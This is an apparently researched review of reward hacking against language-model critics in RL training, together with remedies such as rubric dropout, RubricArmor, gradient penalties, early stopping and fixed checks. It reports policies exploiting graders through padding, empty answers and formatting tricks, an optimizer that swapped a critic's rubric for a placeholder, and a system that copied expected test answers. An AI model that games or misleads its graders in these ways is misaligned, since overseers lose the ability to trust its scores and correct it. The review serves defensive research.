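A phrase like "empty praise" in the description gives away the expected verdict. A fairer test would describe the habit neutrally, alongside useful and harmless habits, and check whether the critic tells them apart. The critic may still condemn empty praise in the abstract but fail to notice it in an answer. The tester should also show the critic ordinary answers with the same fault, written by people or by models that weren't trained against it. If the critic misses the fault in these too, selection didn't cause the failure.

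It isn't always clear whether a critic lacks a concept or has it but fails under selection. A critic may have learned a close neighbour of the right concept, such as "sounds caring" instead of "is caring". The two nearly always occur together in ordinary answers, but training can produce answers that sound caring and do nothing for the user. Rewording the sentence that raised the score can help show which fault is present. If most paraphrases don't raise the score, training has found a rare gap. If almost any caring-sounding sentence does, the critic has the wrong concept.

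### What the existing experiments suggest

The best evidence that drift can come from a question the critic was never asked is the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong critic. The panel models preferred the trained policy when they judged with the rubric and the untrained policy when they judged without it. Since the same models gave both verdicts, they could recognise padding, but the rubric kept that judgment out of the score. Every criterion in the training data had a positive weight, so an answer could never lose points.

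This result concerns the panel, though, and a different model supplied the reward. That critic usually agreed with the panel about the rubric, so it may well share the panel's view of padding, but the result doesn't show this directly. The judges without a rubric also had to rate conciseness, so the comparison shows that they could apply the concept when asked. It doesn't show whether a completely general question would have been enough.

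In another experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues' critic recognised a nonsensical translation when it had a checklist but not when it was asked a general question. A critic that fails the no-rubric test may therefore still have the relevant concept.

Many of the mistakes in the Scale AI experiment fit none of the three explanations neatly. Mahmoud's team gave every grader a general rule to credit a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them. Yet the critics often gave credit for meeting half a requirement, or for merely being on the right topic. The instructions covered these cases, and the critic usually judged them correctly, so it had the concept. The mistakes also existed before selection, because the weak critic already gave false credit to the untrained policy's answers. Most likely, the critics had the concept but applied it inconsistently, and training then favoured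 whatever kind of answer benefited from the lapses.

The stronger-critic test supports this account, because the strong critic made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but fewer of them. If the weak critic had lacked a concept that the strong one had, some kinds of mistake should have almost disappeared with the strong one. Greater capability also brought diminishing returns. GPT-5, which the researchers considered but didn't use as a critic, gave false credit in 4.4% of medical verdicts, compared with 4.8% for the cheaper model they chose.

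Hard judgments separate critics more clearly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automatic grading, cites a test of 18 critics on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria and is 50% for random guessing, ranged from 56% to 85%. The review also cites a case where the fault lay in the rubrics. Policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubric writer had reference answers.

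The clearest sign of a failure under selection comes from Liu and colleagues, whose reference model kept approving needless refusals even after they rewrote its instructions to guard against the trick. This is close to a description test, except that the model had to spot the trick in the answers. The model may still have lacked the concept if it considered the refusals acceptable.

It is much less plausible for the critic that accepted "Thought Process:" as a complete solution, because that critic rejected empty answers to school arithmetic problems when it wasn't given the question.

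### One model, two verdicts

The most direct comparison of a critic with itself involves no training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model improve essays by alternating between two roles for five rounds. As judge, it scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes, and as author it rewrote the essay in response. The only optimization pressure came from rewriting the essay to satisfy the judge.

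The researchers started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vividness of detail, and style. They ran the process with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, letting each role see either one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations produced 92 sequences of essays per model.

Two other judges scored the same essays with the same rubric. One was a group of 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them read each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence. The other, the offline judge, was the same language model without access to the conversation.

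With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the conversation scored the original essays about as people did, then scored the rewritten ones much higher. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's scores stayed high. The offline judge's scores remained close to the human scores.

The judge that overrated the essays and the offline judge that didn't were the same model with the same rubric, so the drift can't be explained by a concept the model lacked or a question missing from the rubric. The difference between them was the conversation. The first judge may have been rewarding the author for following its advice, whether or not the advice had improved the essay, though the experiment doesn't test this.

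Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. This can't fully explain the drift, since the offline judge was that model too. When both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues call some of these trends counterintuitive. Each combination had only 23 essays, so a gap could have been present but too small to detect.

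Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which scores from both the GPT-3.5 judge and the human raters rose steadily. On the other three parts, human scores levelled off after one round or declined in the last few. It is easier to state the rules of punctuation than to define what makes an idea deep, so the critic may drift more where the standard is vaguer.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and by the later rounds people also thought its essays were improving. Newer models may do even better. Pan and colleagues mention concurrent work by Xu and colleagues that found growing score inflation in similar loops but relied mostly on automatic comparisons with reference texts rather than human readers.

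A critic that scores single answers during training is in the same position as the offline judge, so shared conversation can't explain the drift in those experiments. It could add to the drift when a critic sees its own earlier advice.

### Can a good judge serve as a specification?

The question of what critics understand goes back to earlier work in AI safety. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, used stories about genies to show how hard it is to state human wishes. In one, you wish for your mother to be far from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. You left out that you wanted her unharmed, along with countless other things you would never think to mention.

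*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that language models had made part of this problem easier than MIRI's writers had expected. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally asked. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. He stressed that anyone could ask the question and read the answer, so his claim was about more than knowledge hidden inside a model.

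A critic that supplies training rewards is a working version of this proposal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had never expected advanced AI to have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that the hard part was getting the right values into its preferences. His objection concerns what a trained model comes to care about. Another objection, which applies directly to critics, is that a specification has to hold up when something searches for its errors, and a good record on ordinary cases doesn't show that it will. One commenter asked whether a model's good behaviour would survive a large increase in optimization pressure.

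A model can recognise typical examples well but still give high scores to bad examples found by a search. For instance, it can learn what faces look like well enough to produce convincing new ones, yet a search for the image with the highest "face score" may end in something bizarre.

Drift depends on how hard the task is as well as on how well the critic understands quality. Suppose a critic gives full marks to every excellent answer, and one in every 10,000 of the policy's answers is a bad one that also gets full marks. The critic judges the other 99.99% correctly. On an easy task, one answer in 1,000 is excellent, so bad answers make up one in 11 of those with full marks, or 9%. On a hard task, only one in 100,000 is excellent, so bad answers make up ten in 11, or 91%. Training moves the policy towards answers with full marks, so on the hard task it would mostly reinforce bad answers,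 even though the critic understands quality equally well on both. This fits the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, in which the policy learned to exploit critics only on problems it rarely solved.

Barnett's defenders can answer that people fail the same test. The policies that Wen and colleagues trained fooled human judges, who had only a few minutes to assess a persuasive text, yet nobody would conclude that the judges didn't understand or care about the truth. Being fooled by selected answers therefore doesn't show that a critic lacks human values. If the standard is an ordinary person's judgment, a critic may already meet it.

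This is a good defence of the critic's understanding, but it means accepting that matching human judgment isn't enough to make a score safe to maximise. A commenter on Barnett's post illustrated this with a program that dials a random number and asks whoever answers what is good. The program would also be a very short specification of human values, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others objected that a model is far easier to consult than a stranger, because it can read everything relevant, answer as often as necessary and be as capable as the system it advises. These advantages matter when human raters are short of time, but they don't help where the critic and the policy share a blind spot.

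The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Barnett accepted that optimizing a human-level specification to the extreme might expose strange flaws, and regarded this as a further problem to solve. Some of their disagreement also comes from the phrase "human values". It can mean what people say when asked, which models trained on human writing predict well, or what people would conclude after long and careful reflection, which neither critics nor hurried raters measure directly.

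### Designs that need an unexploitable grader

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people should entirely avoid building AI systems in which one part proposes plans, another part grades them, and the first part's only aim is a high grade. The option with the highest estimated value tends to have an inflated estimate. This effect, known as the optimizer's curse, grows with the number of options. In Turner's view, a capable enough planner would therefore end up looking for plans that fool the grader.

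He illustrates this with two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One comes to value hard work, and the other cares only about plans that she would rate highly. They behave alike at first, but then the second child notices that his mother rates a plan more highly if it keeps him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the man. Once he is clever enough, he finds a meaningless series of scribbles and gestures that would get an absurdly high rating.

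Turner adds that the problem doesn't depend on how complicated the goal is. He expects a grader to fail against a strong enough planner even when the goal is to plant flowers or play noughts and crosses. If he is right, a critic's failure under heavy pressure is weak evidence about human values in particular. The experiments give this some support. Zhao and colleagues' critic only had to compare a solution with a reference answer, and Lyu and colleagues' critics marked mathematics. Policies exploited the critics in both cases, though neither task required much moral judgment.

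Turner's argument doesn't apply directly to training against a critic. It covers only systems that aim for the grade when they choose what to do, and does not cover using a grader to teach a model other goals. Best-of-n sampling fits the argument most closely, because it selects directly for a high score. A policy that acts on its beliefs about what graders reward also comes close, and the later checkpoints of o3 increasingly acted this way.

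Turner's critics replied that removing the grader moves the risk elsewhere. If developers want a system to value diamonds but accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds, it may learn to value the pictures, which is a bad outcome even with no grader to fool. They also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system it grades can't find its errors. Another critic thought Turner's case was really against simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. Turner answered that a system doesn't search for flaws in its own values as it would in a grader's ratings, so values can be slightly wrong without disaster.

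Experiments with AI critics can't settle what a far more capable planner would do. They give some support to the idea that a grader can be good enough for a particular policy, since training never exploited patterns with low exposure in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. But the same grader may not be good enough for another policy, or for the same policy after more training.

### What exploitation and its absence can prove

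When a policy exploits a critic, that doesn't prove the critic lacks understanding. In the CHERRL experiments by Wang and colleagues, the policy usually learned to collect the planted bonus, while a copy of the same critic kept scoring the same answers without it. The policy's behaviour showed what the reward favoured, but not what the critic could have judged under other instructions.

Exploitation shows that the policy could reach answers that the critic scored too highly. To conclude that the critic doesn't understand a habit the policy exploited, a tester would have to rule out that the critic was never asked about it, and that the critic understands it but misjudges answers optimized against its scores. Even then, the result would cover only that habit, since a critic might understand honesty well and tact poorly.

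When optimization pressure is low, the absence of exploitation is even weaker evidence that the critic is sound. In two of the CHERRL runs, the policy never learned to exploit the planted flaw, and a developer who saw only those runs might have judged the critic sound.

Early improvement is also weak evidence that a critic understands human values, because a poor critic can produce it, as one apparently did in Goel and colleagues' work on research plans. A longer period without visible drift doesn't guarantee much either. Someone who stopped Liu and colleagues' runs before the scores shot up would probably have found little reason to doubt the reasoning critics.

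## What slows or stops the drift?

Any critic is likely to have flaws that a policy can learn to exploit if training runs long enough, so developers look for ways to make exploitation slower, less damaging or easier to undo. They can change the rubric, the critic, how the policy learns or the rule for accepting the result.

### Hiding part of the rubric

With a fixed rubric, a policy that can satisfy "well organised" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary earns that point at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria before each step and calculates the reward from the rest. At least three criteria always remain, and the same criteria apply to all answers to a given prompt, which keeps their scores comparable. The critic still marks the whole rubric in one call and the program ignores the marks for the removed criteria,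 so the method needs no extra calls.

Suppose two answers each score 6 points above their group's average. One owes its whole lead to a single criterion, and the other leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If the program drops each criterion with probability 0.5, both leads shrink to 3 points on average. But the first lead is always either 6 or 0, while the second falls between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. For a dropout rate f, the variance of an answer's lead is

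$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion k and $\delta_k$ is the gap between the answer's mark on it and the group's average mark. This gives 9 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second. Noisy rewards slow learning, so dropout should hold back a trick that satisfies one criterion more than it holds back a general improvement. The trick's average advantage shrinks no more than anyone else's, though, and the researchers offer this argument as intuition rather than as an established mechanism.

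They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the critic. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to test prompts, using rubrics not used in training. Without dropout, the largest policy's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the critic's score climbed to 72%. The table shows Claude's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

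| Policy (parameters) | Domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other, so some of the effect is probably real, but its size in medicine is doubtful. The researchers repeated only one of these dropout runs, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy at 50% dropout. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, and the second score is slightly below that of the run without dropout. The science gains for the largest policy are more convincing because they are about twice as large as the gap between those two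 dropout scores.

The researchers recommend dropout rates between 30% and 50%. In a wider test on medical prompts, a rate of 60% scored worse than no dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover everything that makes an answer good. A rate of 40% barely helped, which again suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Between its peak and step 600, the largest science policy lost 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. GPT-4o mini still gave credit that Claude rejected on 29.5% of science criteria, down from 37.3%.

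Part of the remaining problem is that rubrics contain redundant criteria. If three criteria cover nearly the same thing, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a unit. This raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of size and domain. The largest gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs, and in the earlier pair the grouped version scored 1.1 points lower.

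No kind of dropout can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. If a rubric doesn't penalise false statements or padding, as with most of the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, no random subset of its criteria will either.

### Repairing the rubric

RubricArmor looks for such gaps before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a question about the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks from a rubric that checks only the name. Their method searches for answers like this one and uses them to improve the rubric:

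1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault.
2. The critic marks the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the fault is present and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The critic marks the answer again. The program keeps the new rubric only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact.

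The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. For more than half of the prompts, it stopped after the first three rounds. The process runs only once per prompt, and the finished rubric is used throughout training.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. With the repaired rubrics, the critic picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Both halves of the attack mattered, since accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate fault. The rubrics hardly grew, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came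 from better criteria.

Better rubrics also produced better policies, but the gains were smaller. The researchers trained three Qwen models on 2,000 user requests and had GPT-4.1 compare their answers with a reference model's, adjusting for length. The smallest model won 15.6% of comparisons before training, 18.2% after training on the unrepaired rubrics, 22.8% with the best competing method and 24.3% with RubricArmor. For the model that was strongest before training, the corresponding figures were 40.0%, 41.7%, 42.2% and 42.4%.

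These runs give little evidence about drift. With 128 prompts per update and three passes over the data, each policy received only about 47 updates, and the researchers didn't track quality during training. They describe their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking as indirect. The same model also played every role except the critic, so if it doesn't recognise a fault, the attacker won't use that fault and the quality judge won't confirm it.

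Other developers rewrite rubrics during training. Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2025 to find new criteria by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. EvoRubrics trains a rubric writer alongside the policy, updating both at each step. Yang, Zhang and colleagues object that such methods react only to faults the policy has already shown. RubricArmor, by contrast, covers only faults that its attacker can generate. The two approaches could be combined, but the RubricArmor experiments don't include a rubric that changes during training. Updates would probably have to be frequent, because blocking a known exploit delayed the first exploit by only 10 or 20 steps in the mathematics runs of Lyu and colleagues.

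### Using several critics

Before rubrics became common, researchers tried to limit overoptimization by scoring each answer with several reward models. When the models make different errors, a developer can reduce the effect of those errors by using the lowest score, or by lowering the average when the models disagree. Suppose three reward models give the short answer about bread 0.62, 0.60 and 0.64, and give the misleading checklist 0.64, 0.35 and 0.41. The first model scores the checklist higher, but the lowest scores are 0.60 for the short answer and 0.35 for the checklist, so the short answer gets the higher reward. If all three models overrated the checklist, taking the lowest score wouldn't help.

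Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles of this kind mitigate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Some reward hacking probably remains because models fitted to similar data share errors. Yang, Guo and colleagues add that a developer has to train and run every extra reward model, and they present dropout as a substitute that needs less computation because it varies the criteria within a single critic.

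Later results with language models as critics suggest that adding more critics is unlikely to help by itself. Zhao and colleagues had one critic reason and then took the majority of five verdicts, but it still accepted about half of the empty answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak critic and a strong one from different model families made the same three kinds of mistake in similar proportions. A panel might still catch mistakes that its members make on different answers, but each member requires another set of model calls for every answer in training.

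### Avoiding places where the score jumps

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point, however good or bad the answers there are. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead try to keep the policy where the critic is more likely to be right. They assume that true quality usually changes gradually between similar answers, so if adding a pair of brackets raises a critic's rating from 1 to 5, the new rating is probably a mistake.

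The gradient of the average score measures how steeply that score changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of its squared size:

$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

Here φ stands for the policy's parameters, J for its average score from the critic and γ for the strength of the penalty. The training program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how to adjust the parameters to shrink the gradient. In one of the researchers' set-ups, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but producing the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took about 1% longer.

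The most informative test used school mathematics problems. The critic, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, received the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. A program then checked the trained policies' answers to new problems.

| Training | Accuracy, 0.5-billion policy | Accuracy, 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| critic, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
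| critic, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| critic, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| program that checks answers, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. In runs like these, policies filled their answers with needless brackets and invented formatting tags, which the critic rated highly. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and worked clearly better than the KL penalty. Even with the gradient penalty, the critic was less useful than a program that checks answers, so some of the critic's errors still did harm.

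On general requests, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of comparisons when trained with the gradient penalty and 52.8% when trained with the KL penalty. This evidence is weaker because, as in AlpacaFarm, the same model (here GPT-4.1 nano) both labelled the training pairs and judged the results.

The method targets narrow peaks in the score, but some errors are broader. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could favour a region where the score is wrong but changes little, which would make a small gradient falsely reassuring. They didn't observe this. It seems most likely with the milder habits described earlier. If a critic gives slightly more credit to nearly any longer or kinder answer, the score rises gradually, and no single phrase makes it jump. The theory behind the method also assumes that answers can vary continuously, which text can't, and the policies in the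 experiments had at most 3 billion parameters.

### Stopping early

Stopping training at the right moment can help nearly as much as a better-designed reward. In the Rubric Dropout experiment, the largest policy's best medical score was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. Its best science score was 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it. Dropout helped mostly by reducing how much the score fell when training continued past the best point.

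It is hard to know when to stop training, because the critic's score keeps rising after actual quality peaks. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the peak with a second model that costs 20 times as much per token as the critic. A developer could also track the self-internalization gap, which can be measured with only the policy, or have an agent search the training logs.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Gnani.AI, which builds models for English and Indian languages. In an unreleased research branch, the team trained a 26-billion-parameter critic to compare pairs of answers, then trained a policy against it. They evaluated the policy at step 20 to limit drift, even though a different checkpoint scored higher with the critic.

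By step 20 the policy had gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but it had lost 24 to 38 points on tasks where the answer is a few words from a passage. The right words still appeared about as often, but the policy now put them in a full sentence, which lowers a score based on word overlap. Translation suffered more. In translation into English, the share of output in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, because the policy often copied the source text instead. These faults persisted later in the run. Stopping at step 20 may have kept them from growing, but they had already appeared by then.

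The team also had to control the length of the policy's reasoning, which the critic never saw and so couldn't mark down. They tried three designs:

- **A reward for the shortest reasoning.** The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the critic's score improved.
- **A target length, with a penalty on either side.** Reasoning became 60% shorter, and the policy lost more than 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition.
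- **A penalty only above a generous limit.** The critic's score held up, and the policy had no reason to aim for a particular length. The team adopted this design.

A reward for being short keeps increasing until the output is empty, and writing less is easier than answering better. A penalty above a length limit doesn't reduce the reward for outputs that stay below it. *How2Everything* used a target length in its reward, but each of its tasks had a reference answer of about the right length, and no such reference exists for reasoning.

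Raj's team tried to steady the training by giving 30% of the prompts to programs that check answers, and this failed for a statistical reason. The training method learns from differences between 16 answers to one prompt, so a group that is all right or all wrong teaches it nothing. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a group is

$$p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}$$

This is 44% when p is 0.95 and almost zero when p is 0.5. Many of the problems were too easy or too hard, and the program discarded 35% to 49% of the groups with checkable answers. It kept every group that the critic scored, so the share of checkable prompts that influenced the policy was closer to 20% than 30%. The team stopped the run after 30 steps.

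Repairing the policy afterwards did work. The team used the model from before the critic's training as a teacher. The drifted policy wrote answers, and further training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. This process, called distillation, recovered 81% of the losses on the six benchmarks that had declined. The policy kept all of its 8.8-point gain on the test of general knowledge and reasoning, about three quarters of its gains in coding and mathematics, and at least half of its gains on three other exam-style benchmarks. It kept only a third of its gain on graduate-level science questions. The practice prompts contained no translation or passage questions, so the policy relearned its habits on those tasks from the teacher's probabilities rather than from examples.

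Distillation had side effects, including a loss of 4.8 points on school mathematics in Indian languages. It also requires an earlier model without the fault, so it can't remove a fault that was there from the start.

### Checks that overrule the critic

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a critic should advise on whether to accept a change but never make the final decision. His evidence comes from several months of running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise a score. The models' parameters don't change, so the findings apply to trained policies only by analogy.

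An early version of the system tried to make a critic of computer code agree with expert ratings from 1 to 5. The optimizing model replaced the critic's rubric with a placeholder. The critic then returned text without any ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the experts' average than the critic's real ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the empty rubric as the best.

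Wahi's later design checks each proposed change in three stages. First, simple programs limit how much the change can add, look for wording that tells a model to read files or run commands, and confirm that the instructions still produce output in the right form. A critic then reviews the wording, but it can't overrule a rejection by the programs. Finally, the system reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

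In about 50 rounds of changes, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the programs and the critic had both approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Most of the other seven changes broke a rule about files or length. The count is slightly high because it includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi says a person caught.

He also recommends planting a test that a system can pass only by cheating. One contract test wrongly required the system to report a full stop as a serious violation. A system that scored 100% passed this test too, because it was copying the expected answers from stored files.

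Wahi tried to improve the code critic itself in six rounds, using 54 directories of code with reference ratings.

| Round | Change to the critic | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | score limits for one kind of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | score limits for a second kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
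| 6 | explanation before score | 28 | 0.57 |

Changing the rubric brought no improvement, and the only gain came from making the critic write its explanation before its score. Wahi concludes that a critic can ignore advice about what to value but not the order in which it has to write. Three extra matches in single runs are weak evidence for that. Experts also rated only 15 of the directories, and a model supplied the other 39 reference ratings. Viswanathan and colleagues got a much larger improvement by giving a critic a checklist for each prompt, so rubric changes can matter.

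Fixed checks catch only the problems someone thought to list. Wahi's optimizing model could also revise a rejected change up to three times in response to the critic's objections, which gave it a chance to learn what that critic would accept. For a trained policy, a developer could run fixed checks on each saved version, looking for empty answers, sudden growth in length or output in the wrong language. Such checks would have flagged the translation fault at Gnani.AI.

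### What the remedies cost, and who judged them

| Remedy | Extra cost | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | no extra critic calls | Claude Sonnet 4.6, marking rubrics |
| RubricArmor | several rounds of model calls per prompt, before training | answer pairs with a known better answer; GPT-4.1 |
| Gradient penalty | about 1% more time per step in one set-up | correct answers in mathematics; GPT-4.1 nano |
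| Distillation from an earlier model | a further training run | mostly benchmarks with reference answers |
| Fixed checks | almost nothing for the programs | human labels for contracts; mostly a model's ratings for code |

Measuring quality usually takes the most resources. In one of Wahi's runs, the models that diagnosed, wrote and reviewed a change used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million. Similarly, early stopping shortens training, but someone has to keep grading the policy.

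None of these experiments had people compare policies trained with and without the remedy. The best evidence from human raters is for stopping training early. In AlpacaFarm, raters preferred policies from the middle of training to later ones, although those policies had learned from human labels.

When a task has a correct answer, a program that checks it is more reliable than either kind of judge, so the mathematics result for the gradient penalty is the most reliable in the table. That result covers only faults that make a right answer wrong. The evidence that dropout and repaired rubrics help with padding, needless reassurance and stock phrases comes from judgments by other language models, which may share the critic's biases.
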